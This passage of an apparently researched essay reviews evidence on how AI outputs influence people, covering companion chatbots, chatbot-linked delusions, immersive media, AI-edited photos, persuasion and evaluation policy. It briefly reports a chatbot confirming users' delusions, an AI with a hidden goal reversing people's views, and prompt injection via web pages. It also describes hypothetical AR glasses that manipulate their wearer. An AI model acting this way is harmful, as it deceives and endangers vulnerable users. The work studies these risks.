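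Using a relationship-seeking AI for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Talking about emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than talking about politics did. But people who discussed emotions were no worse off than those who had only one conversation all month, and people who discussed politics were better off.

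*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for how long people talked, the engaging voice made them slightly less dependent than text did, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

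The trial is better known for its finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness but did not control how long they talked. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether they would have become less lonely without it.

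The two trials also produced conflicting results on personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more after emotional conversations than after political ones, by 8.6 points out of 100. Fang and colleagues found that people given personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. The different comparison groups might explain this, since people who chose their own topics could also choose personal ones.

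Memory had less effect than might be expected. In the British trial, it made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points out of 100, but most of its other effects were too small to detect. The relationship-seeking versions seemed personalised to people even when they had no memory. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt increasingly well understood.

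### Delusions linked to chatbots

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, for example, that strangers are sending them coded messages. Doctors have reported patients whose delusions began or worsened while they were using chatbots heavily. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but it is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the reports can suggest how chatbots might contribute to psychosis but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

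One difficulty is telling whether chatbot use worsens an illness or results from it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and gave him medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents reported that he now spent most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot might have helped keep the illness going, but the reported increase in use came after the diagnosis, so the illness could also have made him withdraw from other people and talk to the AI instead.

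Other causes can be present too, such as the drug-related illness named in the title of *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have been including new technologies in their delusions for over a century.

Even the number of cases is uncertain. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists numbered "cases", but they include an expert commentary and a literature review as well as reports about patients.

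There is better evidence that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions, which is one step in the suggested mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users they were right about being under surveillance or being prophets. The users often built on each confirmation, so their claims became more elaborate as the conversation went on. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that sycophancy and invented information combine with heavy use and a person's existing vulnerability to feed delusions. They call this mechanism provisional.

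The main population figure is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. This is an automated count of signs in messages, and it includes people who would have been ill anyway. If 2 in 10,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be 160,000 new cases a year among 800 million users. Many of those people would probably discuss their delusions with a chatbot, so doctors would see alarming chat histories even if chatbots had no effect.

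To detect whether chatbot use affects the risk of psychosis, researchers would need to compare how often psychosis begins among similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all, and record when the use and the symptoms started. Testing whether chatbots confirm delusions is reasonable even before such studies are done, because confirming a delusion could harm someone who is already ill, whatever caused the illness.

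### Duration and content

If longer use made influence deeper, the same chatbot should have a greater effect after a month of use than after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues came close to testing this. Alongside the main trial, they had 1,506 other people talk to the chatbot once and surveyed them a month later. The table shows how much higher people scored, out of 100, after using a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

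| Outcome | One conversation | A month of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 (could be chance) | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 0.9 (could be chance) | 4.9 |

Repetition seems to matter, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. How recently people had used the AI could also explain part of the difference, because the first group had gone a month without it while the second had just been using it.

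Content clearly also matters, since everyone in the month-long group had the same schedule and the results still depended on how the AI behaved. Some effects also appeared early and then stopped growing. After about a week, people in the British trial had settled on how much they saw the AI as a friend or a tool. People in the sycophancy trial also shifted early toward asking the AI for advice, and the shift lasted all three weeks.

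More time with a chatbot does not always bring people closer to it. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people grew closer to the chatbot with or without personalisation, but Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by the AI as the month went on. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments about basic income, familiarity did not make an assistant's passing remarks very persuasive.

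Duration alone is therefore a poor measure of depth. Long use may deepen influence when it leads people to stop checking what they are told, but these trials mostly measured feelings, habits and intentions. Researchers could test this by having the same assistant give people the same good and bad advice, either on the first day or after two months. In a hypothetical result, 60% of new users follow the good advice and 20% follow the bad, compared with 75% and 55% of long-term users. The assistant would be more persuasive after two months, but the gap would have fallen from 40 points to 20, so its influence would depend less on the quality of the advice.

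Many participants can drop out of an experiment that lasts several weeks, which could bias its results. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) registered 2,644 Italians for *Talk2AI*, a collection of weekly debates with chatbots, but only 814 completed all four sessions.

A developer would also need to examine whole relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Such a safeguard would treat "Go 80/20" the same way whether the saver was about to ask for the reasons or had stopped asking weeks ago.

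## Immersive media, perception and memory

Grade 5, immersive influence, covers outputs that change what a person seems to see, hear or remember before the person weighs any claim. In the savings example, the saver stands in a simulated copy of her kitchen and opens a statement showing that her money is gone. She knows the scene is simulated, but she briefly reacts as if the loss were real, rather than as she would to a written description of it.

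The grade includes at least four effects, and an output can have one without the others.

| Effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The person feels that they are in a simulated place | The saver's stomach drops in the virtual kitchen |
| Perceptual bias | Their judgements of what is in front of them drift in one direction | An app keeps describing flat price charts as falling, and the saver starts to see falls in them too |
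| False memory | They recall something that did not happen | She remembers a warning on a leaflet that appeared only in an AI-edited photo of it |
| Subliminal influence | Something they do not notice affects a choice | The app flashes a fund's logo too briefly for her to see |

### Feeling present

The word *immersion* is often used for both the equipment and the experience. *Experiencing an art education program through immersive virtual reality or iPad* explains that the virtual-reality researcher Mel Slater separates the two. He uses *immersion* for properties of the system, such as its field of view and frame rate, and *presence* for the user's feeling of being somewhere else.

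Virtual reality headsets greatly increase users' sense of presence. *Believing Is Seeing* compared two versions of a training exercise for anxiety. People who did it in virtual reality rated their sense of presence at 4.97 on average, compared with 3.33 for those who did the standard version (d = 1.47).

It is much less clear that presence changes what people do afterwards. The review *Immersive Virtual Reality for Health Promotion and Primary Prevention in Psychology* found mixed results in comparisons of headsets with flat screens and other ordinary formats. In one study, people who used virtual reality to practise avoiding risks retained the skills better than people who used role-play. However, headsets did not consistently improve knowledge or physical activity. *Virtual Reality in Prevention and Treatment of Substance‐Related Disorders*, a review of addiction trials, calls the added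 value of deeper immersion uncertain because researchers have not systematically compared different levels of immersion.

Novelty may explain some of the benefits. In *A controlled trial of a co-designed virtual reality experience*, students felt calmer and happier after headset sessions than after watching a video, but the difference appeared mostly in the first two days. A single-session experiment could therefore overstate a headset's effect on someone who wears one every week.

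### Borrowing another body

A headset can also give people a different body, which they see when they look down and which moves as they move. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, gave 90 women either a Black or a White virtual body and had them follow a virtual Tai Chi teacher. They measured implicit racial bias by how quickly participants paired faces of each race with pleasant and unpleasant words. White participants who had the Black body showed less bias, even a week later.

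The effect can go the other way. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, found that in an unpleasant scene, implicit bias was higher among White participants given a Black virtual body. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* reports a reduction in a neutral scene and notes that two earlier studies that found an increase both used negative or stressful scenes.

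None of these scenes gave participants a reason to think better or worse of Black people. If a scene's mood can determine whether bias rises or falls, the process seems insensitive to reasons, even when the result is welcome. But these tests measure quick associations, and a change in scores does not show that anyone will treat other people differently.

### Judgements that drift towards an AI's

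An AI can shift people's judgements of what they see even when no headset is involved. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

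A new group of people then judged similar sets. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They called 49.9% of the sets "more sad" before seeing any of the AI's answers, and 61.4% in their initial answers by the last of six rounds. They were not just copying the AI, because they gave each initial answer before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces.

People who saw answers from other humans did not drift in this way, partly because the humans were less biased than the AI. The label also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the AI's answers came from a human, the figure reached only 55.3%.

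The faces may have started to look sadder to people, or people may have learned to answer "more sad" more often when unsure, while seeing the same thing as before. Either way, the AI had changed how they would judge the next set of faces.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An AI that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points increased people's overestimates from 0.6 points to 2.7, while an accurate AI reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two AIs influenced people equally by the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational to learn from a system that seems better at the task, but people learned about as much from the inaccurate AI.

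The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants saw some of these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. When asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six portraits, they chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The researchers did not test how long any of these changes last.

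### Influences too faint to notice

Scientists usually call a stimulus subliminal if it is strong enough to affect a person's behaviour but too weak for the person to be aware of it (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, 2023).

Research has found only weak effects from subliminal techniques, although they are widely feared and the EU's AI Act names them in one of its bans. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, the effects tend to disappear after about a tenth of a second, and they seem able to trigger an action only if the person already intends to do it. A flashed logo might influence which fund a saver picks when she is about to choose one, but it would not make her open an investment account.

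Such effects are also hard to study. One person may see a flash that another misses, and someone who sees it in the morning may miss it when tired. Researchers often have to rely on people's own reports of whether they saw anything.

An influence that people do not notice can still depend on good reasons. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car's seat and seatbelt vibrated faintly to signal the driver's energy use. The data suggested that people drove more efficiently, including those who said they had not felt the vibrations. Unlike a subliminally flashed logo, the vibrations carried accurate information about the driving.

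AI makes another kind of faint influence possible. An adversarial image is a picture with small changes calculated to make a neural network misidentify it. People usually see the changes as meaningless noise, if they see them at all. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the changes also affect people. In one experiment, the researchers showed 389 people two nearly identical versions of a picture of, for example, an omelette. They had altered one version to make neural networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as something else. They then asked which version looked more like a cat.

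People chose the "cat" version 52% of the time when the changes were at most 2 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network chose it 85.3% of the time. People could look for as long as they liked, and the effect grew with larger changes.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Veerabadran and colleagues answered part of this objection by asking opposite questions about the same pair of pictures and getting different answers. The effect is probably real, but it redirected only about 2 choices in 100, and people looking for a cat in a picture of an omelette have almost nothing else to go on. The researchers warn that a weak effect could still matter across a large population. They did not test the more worrying possibility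 that such changes could make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Photos that rewrite memories

People can acquire false memories from words alone. In one study, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues led about a quarter of participants to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, although it had never happened. In a larger replication, 35% of participants formed the false memory.

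Loftus also co-authored the main experimental study of AI-edited pictures. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photos for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two more. Participants then saw the photos again in one of four versions. In the edited versions, AI had altered 12 of the photos, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The researchers then asked participants about details of the originals.

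| What people saw the second time | False memories out of 12 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original photos | 2.3 | 19% |
| AI-generated videos of the originals | 2.8 | 24% |
| AI-edited photos | 3.8 | 31% |
| AI-generated videos of the edited photos | 4.6 | 39% |

People who saw videos made from edited photos formed roughly twice as many false memories as people who saw only the original photos, an increase of about 2.4 per person. They were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories.

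The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, so the total includes bad guesses. Even people who saw the same photos twice got 19% wrong. Other participants may have remembered the edited photo correctly but forgotten which set it came from. The test took place minutes after participants saw the photos, so it did not measure whether the errors would last.

Participants made these errors even though the researchers had told them they would see "filtered" versions and had labelled the second set as AI-enhanced. Every group saw a label, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels helped.

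The experiment also did not include a written description of the same false details. In an earlier study of deepfakes (fabricated videos or recordings of real people), the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn found that a fake video was no more likely to create a false memory than the same false story in text. Pictures may therefore be one of several ways to distort a memory, and not clearly the strongest.

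### Video against text

It would make sense to put immersive media at the top of the scale if seeing something were far more persuasive than reading about it. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, using 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. One experiment used political adverts and the other used popular videos about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the clip, read a detailed transcript or received nothing.

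| Effect, in standard deviations | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video over text, on belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video over text, on attitudes | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Text over nothing, on attitudes | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Someone who watches a senator call for free college is more convinced that the senator said it than someone who reads a transcript, but only slightly more inclined to agree. Video's persuasive advantage might be even smaller over good writing, since a transcript is a dull way to present an argument. On the other hand, the experiment showed everyone the message. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *Is watching believing?* that video might attract more attention than text in a real feed.

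Video is sometimes more effective than text. In *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a trial of an obesity programme in the Netherlands, both versions reduced how much people ate, but only the video version reduced their body mass index.

The evidence on fabricated video is similar. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). In a second task, people did worst on a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial remark about tax, which only 21% correctly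 identified, while 89% spotted a fake of Donald Trump resigning.

Barari and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and fabricated videos have become much more realistic since. This may change the result less than one would expect. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible and audible flaws reduce a video's credibility only slightly, so removing them should make a fake only slightly more credible. However, video can also contain clues that help people recognize a fake. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that people could tell real speeches from invented ones more easily on video than in a transcript, and a perfect fake would remove that advantage.

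Persuasive power is therefore a poor reason to put grade 5 above the others. The stronger reason is that false experiences damage the evidence people use to check everything else. A saver who reads that a fund has collapsed can look for the fund's statement. But if an AI has altered her photo of the statement, or her memory of it, she may check carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

That reason applies to only some immersive outputs. It covers an edited photo on a phone, but not a virtual balcony that a patient knows is virtual. Grade 5 would make more sense if it were limited to outputs that lead people to mistake something fabricated for something they saw, heard or remember. Presence, like personalisation, could then be a separate note on how a message reaches someone. The virtual kitchen would become an emotional appeal with high presence, and the evaluator would ask whether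 the dread it causes fits the saver's real risk.

### Arguments spoken aloud

A voice might also make an AI more influential by making it sound like a person. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the AI to take a particular side or gave it no side, but never told it to persuade.

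When the AI was assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough, people's opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view. When it was assigned the opposite view, they moved 0.38 points towards that one. When it was assigned no side, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The difference may come from the arguments. The AI introduced evidence in 98% of conversations on the more persuasive side and 88% on the other. When people disagreed with it, it responded to their reasons 83% of the time on the more persuasive side and 24.5% on the other. GPT-4o may lean towards feminism, or good arguments for the other view may be harder to find.

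Flattery was associated with how persuasive people thought the AI was, but not with changes in their opinions. This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't change opinions, because fewer than one in ten conversations contained no flattery.

A shift of 0.96 points out of 10 is close to the average shift of 9.4 points out of 100 in the typed British conversations, but the topics and instructions differed. Frantzi and colleagues had no group that typed, so their experiment cannot show how much the voice contributed to the shift.

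### Glasses that watch the wearer

Virtual reality replaces a person's surroundings, while augmented reality adds things to them. Louis Rosenberg, who worked on an early augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in the 1990s, thinks combining this technology with AI is especially dangerous.

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) imagines a man in a coffeehouse who wears AI glasses and is thinking of buying a car. While he looks away, the glasses add a couple to the next table. He overhears them praising their new car and takes them for real customers. The glasses track his gaze, pupils and breathing. When he seems interested in the engine, the couple talk about performance, and when his attention drifts during a remark about the sound system, they drop the subject.

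Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat. The system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process until it gets the result a sponsor has paid for. The wearer takes part in the conversation without knowing it, through reactions he does not control.

Some parts of this argument rest on measurements or existing products, and others are predictions.

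| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| People accept virtual objects as real parts of a room if sight, sound and touch agree | Measured in the 1990s: a delay of only 70 milliseconds could spoil the effect |
| Consumer headsets can hold virtual objects steady in a real room | Existing products, including Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 |
| A face that borrows a few of the viewer's own features seems more trustworthy | Measured, according to Rosenberg, but not in augmented reality |
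| Wearers will mistake a virtual couple for real customers | Forecast |
| Adjusting to gaze and breathing will make persuasion much more effective | Forecast |
| AI glasses may replace the phone as people's main device within five years | Forecast |

Rosenberg (2026) also predicts that AI will reshape society within four to seven years. The essay describes wearable AI as a prosthetic rather than a tool, because it acts on its user as well as carrying out their commands.

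The closest evidence on the feedback loop comes from text, and it is modest. In the British experiments, conversation was only a few points more persuasive than a fixed message, and tailoring the replies to the person added little. But those models could not see anyone's face, and they interacted with people for minutes rather than all day. The same experiments give stronger support to Rosenberg's point that an AI can cite facts faster than a person can check them. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* offers a little evidence on how glasses might affect perception. Its participants saw an AI's biased estimates of other people's emotions, and their own impressions of those people shifted to match.

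Rosenberg wants regulators to ban feedback loops that optimise persuasion, and to require virtual advertisements to look different from real objects, perhaps by glowing. The man could tell from a glow that the couple were not customers, but the glow would not stop them from adapting to him. He might also forget it later, much as people misremembered photos that carried a label.

Researchers could test the effect of the feedback loop with existing headsets. Half the participants would meet a virtual couple that adapts to their reactions, and each of the others would watch a recording of a conversation that had adapted to somebody else. Both groups would hear the same words from the same characters, so any difference in how many people wanted the car would come from the feedback.

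## The argument for stricter evaluation, premise by premise

Experiments can measure how much a channel changes people's minds, but they cannot settle how strictly anyone should test it. The case for stricter tests of deeper channels has four premises:

1. Evaluators can order channels by depth.
2. Deeper channels leave people less able to notice, assess and undo an influence.
3. Where people are less able to protect themselves, outside checks should be stricter.
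4. Evaluators can sort outputs by channel before release.

If all four premises are true, a headset scene that recommends the steady fund needs a stricter evaluation than a written answer giving the same advice. This might involve more participants, a longer follow-up, outside testers or less tolerance for harm, and it does not have to lead to a ban.

### Ordering channels by depth

The first premise is easiest to defend in extreme cases. In Douglas's example of getting someone to believe that it will rain, stimulating their brain plainly acts more deeply than pointing at dark clouds. But most AI outputs fall between such extremes, where the four definitions of depth often give conflicting answers.

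A scale of manipulation would not avoid the problem. Douglas considers replacing the idea of mental interference with manipulation, which has a large philosophical literature, but doubts that manipulation is a single kind of thing. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly uses brain stimulation to alter someone's beliefs. That is surely interference, but on Robert Noggle's influential account it may not be manipulation unless the new beliefs are false, irrational or otherwise faulty. A scale of manipulation might therefore put the secret stimulation at the bottom.

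Defenders of the premise could settle on reason-insensitivity and accept that some outputs will tie. Evaluators could then rank the scam email to the widow above the doctor's tailored explanation. But both messages are at grade 4, so this ranks individual outputs rather than channels. The first premise therefore holds for many pairs of outputs, but not for the current five grades.

### Levy's parity principle

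The second premise fits some cases well. A saver who reads a list of a fund's losses can see that someone is making a case, question it and look up the gains. But if an edited photo has changed what she remembers, she may not be able to do any of these things.

In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz makes a similar case against direct interventions, which regularly bypass a person's resistance and control. AI outputs are indirect, but some might bypass these defences in other ways, for example by changing a memory.

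In the seminar talk *Cognitive Enhancement*, Neil Levy argues for the ethical parity principle, which holds that the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant and only the effect on the person matters. Under this principle, if a headset scene and a written answer affect a saver in the same way, evaluators have no reason to test the scene more strictly just because it uses a headset.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a blog post about the talk, describes Levy's main example. Someone could become more individualistic because they read the complete works of the individualist novelist Ayn Rand or because a surgeon operated on their brain while they slept. Levy holds that the person has the same level of control in both cases. The post's objection is that reading takes time, so a reader can decide halfway through that individualism is wrong, whereas the patient wakes up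 changed.

A commenter replied that the principle compares only cases in which all else is equal, and all else is not equal when one case offers an extra chance to reconsider. This seems right, and it makes the principle a weaker objection to the second premise. Levy could agree that an influence is worse if people cannot reconsider it, and still deny that the type of intervention predicts whether they can. If indirect influences currently do more damage than direct ones, as Levy argues, the distinction between them fails even as a rule of thumb.

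Comparing two of Douglas's examples raises a harder problem for Levy. Douglas thinks that secretly lifting Lucien's mood with an electric current wrongs him, but that complimenting a stranger on his outfit wrongs nobody, even though the stranger had no chance to refuse. Suppose the compliment and the current improve someone's mood by the same amount. If only using the current is wrong, the means seem to matter. Levy could answer that the effects differ because the compliment also gives the person a belief he can question. That answer is plausible, but it makes sensitivity to reasons part of the effect, and the best definition of depth measures that sensitivity.

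The parity principle therefore counts against grading by equipment but not against grading by how much control people keep. There is also direct evidence that the five grades are a poor guide to control. In the 2026 debating contest, people barely noticed when an AI's factual claims were inaccurate, whereas users of companion apps readily recognised several emotional tactics as manipulative. The second premise is true of some deep influences, such as false memories, but influence does not become steadily harder to notice from grade 1 to grade 5.

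Levy has also defended a version of the principle based on the idea that the mind literally extends into notebooks and electronic devices. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects that version. Douglas takes no side on whether minds extend this far, but would rather accept that tampering with someone's diary or smartphone can wrong them than give up the right against mental interference. Such tampering matters to evaluators because people rely on diaries and smartphones much as they rely on memory, which can make tampering with either hard to correct.

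### Strauss's persuasion principle

The third premise is familiar from public health. People can usually smell sour milk, but they need someone else to test their water for lead because they can't taste it. European human-rights cases on religious conversion are a closer parallel. According to *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022), the European Court of Human Rights allows people to discuss their beliefs with others but does not permit "exerting improper pressure on people in distress or in need".

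A government that checks speech to protect listeners may also decide what they can hear. In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), the legal scholar David Strauss analysed a limit on this power called the persuasion principle, under which a government may not restrict speech because it fears the speech will persuade people to do something harmful. The Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains how this fits American law. The state can't punish someone merely for arguing that people should break the law, but it can punish speech that is intended and likely to cause immediate lawbreaking, because listeners have no time to deliberate. It can also punish defamation, because a false statement of fact deceives people rather than persuading them.

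The principle supports part of the five-grade scale because it gives more protection to arguments that people can think over than to influence that leaves them no opportunity to think. But it rules out restricting an AI just because its honest arguments are extremely effective. If a chatbot used accurate facts to persuade ten million people to support a foolish policy, the principle would protect that persuasion unless the consequences were severe enough to justify an exception.

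Strauss also warns that a government might claim to object to speech because it is offensive when it really fears that the speech will persuade people. Grading by depth could be abused in a similar way. An official who disliked an AI's politics could call its answers manipulative and subject them to years of tests.

In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, applies free-speech law directly to AI. He argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution gives Americans a right to receive ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959, it ruled that a city could not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public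 would have less to read. An expensive test could likewise lead an AI developer to drop a harmless feature or avoid a controversial topic.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, disagrees with Barthold and places AI outputs in categories that receive less protection than speech. The third premise can hold even if Barthold is right, because the First Amendment restricts the government, and a developer that tests its own chatbot is not censoring anyone. Barthold also counts decisions about a model's guardrails among the choices that the Constitution protects.

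The right to judge ideas for oneself is also a weak defence of influences that people cannot judge. A saver who reads an argument for the risky fund can reject it, but if an app flashes the fund's logo too briefly for her to see, it gives her no idea to judge. The third premise is therefore strongest for hidden influences and weakest for honest arguments, even very persuasive ones.

### Art and therapy

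People also seek out some influences that work without argument. A film can make someone more sympathetic to refugees, and a series of virtual-reality sessions can remove a fear of heights. Levy points out that art may improve people morally even if nobody intended it to. If depth alone determined how strictly outputs were evaluated, a virtual-reality play would need more testing than a plain newsletter that promoted a worthless investment.

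Consent answers part of this objection. Douglas gives the example of a patient who agrees, while well, that a doctor may restrain and sedate him if he becomes delirious. A doctor who later does this interferes with the patient but probably does not infringe his right, because the patient has waived it. The same could apply to headset therapy if the therapist explains the intended change beforehand.

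Consent is less clear with art, because people usually don't know how a film will change them. Ligthart's idea of implicit consent could reasonably extend from newspapers to a film that is the same for every viewer. But if an AI altered the plot for each viewer to make them want to invest in a sponsor's fund, buying a ticket would hardly count as agreeing to that.

Consent can remove the wrong of interfering with someone's mind without removing the risk. A patient may agree to treatment for a fear and end up more afraid, and clinical trials exist partly to detect such harms. So an influence that people welcome may still need strict testing, but the test should check whether they get the change they asked for, not penalise the influence for changing them.

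### Sorting outputs, and getting round the sorting

Akbulut and colleagues provide the best defence of the fourth premise. They argue that evaluators can observe a model's behaviour before release more reliably than its eventual effects on the public. Developers also have a reason to look for attempts at manipulation, since even a failed attempt causes process harm. Existing benchmarks already look for some of these attempts. DarkBench, for example, tests models for sycophancy and for tactics that keep users from leaving.

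But Akbulut and colleagues think benchmarks are not enough, because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a real person's mind, and their own counts of manipulative cues were a poor guide to whether it did.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) objects more broadly that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents. It also warns that a few non-technical prompts can make a model manipulative. A bank might take a chatbot that passed every test and instruct it to steer customers towards the bank's own funds. An outsider could also plant instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads. In either case, the developer's tests would not have covered the chatbot as customers use it.

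Sorting by channel also gives companies a way to evade strict tests. Suppose a regulator requires a large trial for emotional appeals but only a quick fact-check for factual reports. A savings app earns a commission on the risky fund, which it promotes with a frightening video about inflation. To avoid the trial, it replaces the video with a chatbot that lists accurate figures about inflation and the fund's best years. Customers may buy just as much of the fund, but the app now needs only the fact-check.

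In the Google DeepMind experiments, an AI with a hidden goal reversed people's views on public policy almost as often when told not to deceive as when told to manipulate. These results suggest that a company trying to avoid regulation might lose little persuasive power by switching to factual language, though the experiments did not involve such a company.

Evaluators could make evasion harder by testing how people respond as well as how the output looks. The chatbot's list of facts would do badly on the reason-sensitivity test if it persuaded savers whether or not the fund suited them. Evaluators could also repeat the test after a bank or other customer changed the chatbot's instructions. The fourth premise then becomes the more modest claim that evaluators can make a provisional classification before release, but need human trials to check it and may have to revise it later.

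### An illustrative calculation

Even if all four premises were true, depth would not measure how many people an output reaches. Suppose two campaigns spread a false rumour that the steady fund is about to collapse, one through plain written reports and the other through a convincing headset scene of a bank run.

People still misled = people reached × share shifted × share not corrected

| | Factual campaign | Immersive campaign |
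|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who come to believe the rumour | 10% | 30% |
| Share of believers whom nobody corrects | 40% | 90% |
| People still misled | 40,000 | 2,700 |

The immersive campaign is much more dangerous per person. It misleads 27% of its audience (30% × 90%), compared with 4% for the factual campaign. Depth can help predict both the 30% and the 90%, since a deeper influence may shift more people and be harder to correct. But the factual campaign misleads almost 15 times as many people in total because it reaches 100 times as many. The immersive campaign would have to reach about 148,000 people to mislead as many.

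By these figures, a safeguard could also help more people in the factual campaign than in the immersive one. If a public correction reduced the share of uncorrected believers in the factual campaign from 40% to 30%, 10,000 fewer people would remain misled, while preventing the entire immersive campaign would help only 2,700.

Counting the people misled is still a crude way to measure harm. If each person misled by the factual campaign lost $50 and each person misled by the immersive one lost $1,000, the immersive campaign would be worse, with total losses of $2.7 million compared with $2 million. Even if nobody loses money, it matters how important the change to a person's mind is. Douglas compares mental interference to a breach of privacy, which may be more serious when it reveals more sensitive information.

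The calculation also leaves out some concerns about power. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna deliberately considers an AI that persuades with genuine evidence and arguments. McKenna doubts that AI will become vastly more persuasive than humans, but worries that a few powerful organisations could dominate public debate by producing so many of the arguments in circulation. This could happen without anyone believing anything false, in which case the formula would give a total of zero.

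### Other bases for grading

Depth also has rivals as a basis for grading, and each could identify risks that depth misses.

| Basis | What evaluators would ask | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How much harm did the output cause? | Measures the thing people most want to prevent | Serious harm may become visible only after release |
| Capability | How far can the model change people's minds when it tries? | Researchers can test it before release | A good teacher may score as highly as a skilled manipulator |
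| Vulnerability | Who will use the product, and how easily could it harm them? | Directs attention to people who need protection | Developers may not know who is vulnerable, or when |
| Intent | What did the developer or customer want the AI to do? | Exposes hidden commercial or political aims | Harm can occur without anyone intending it |

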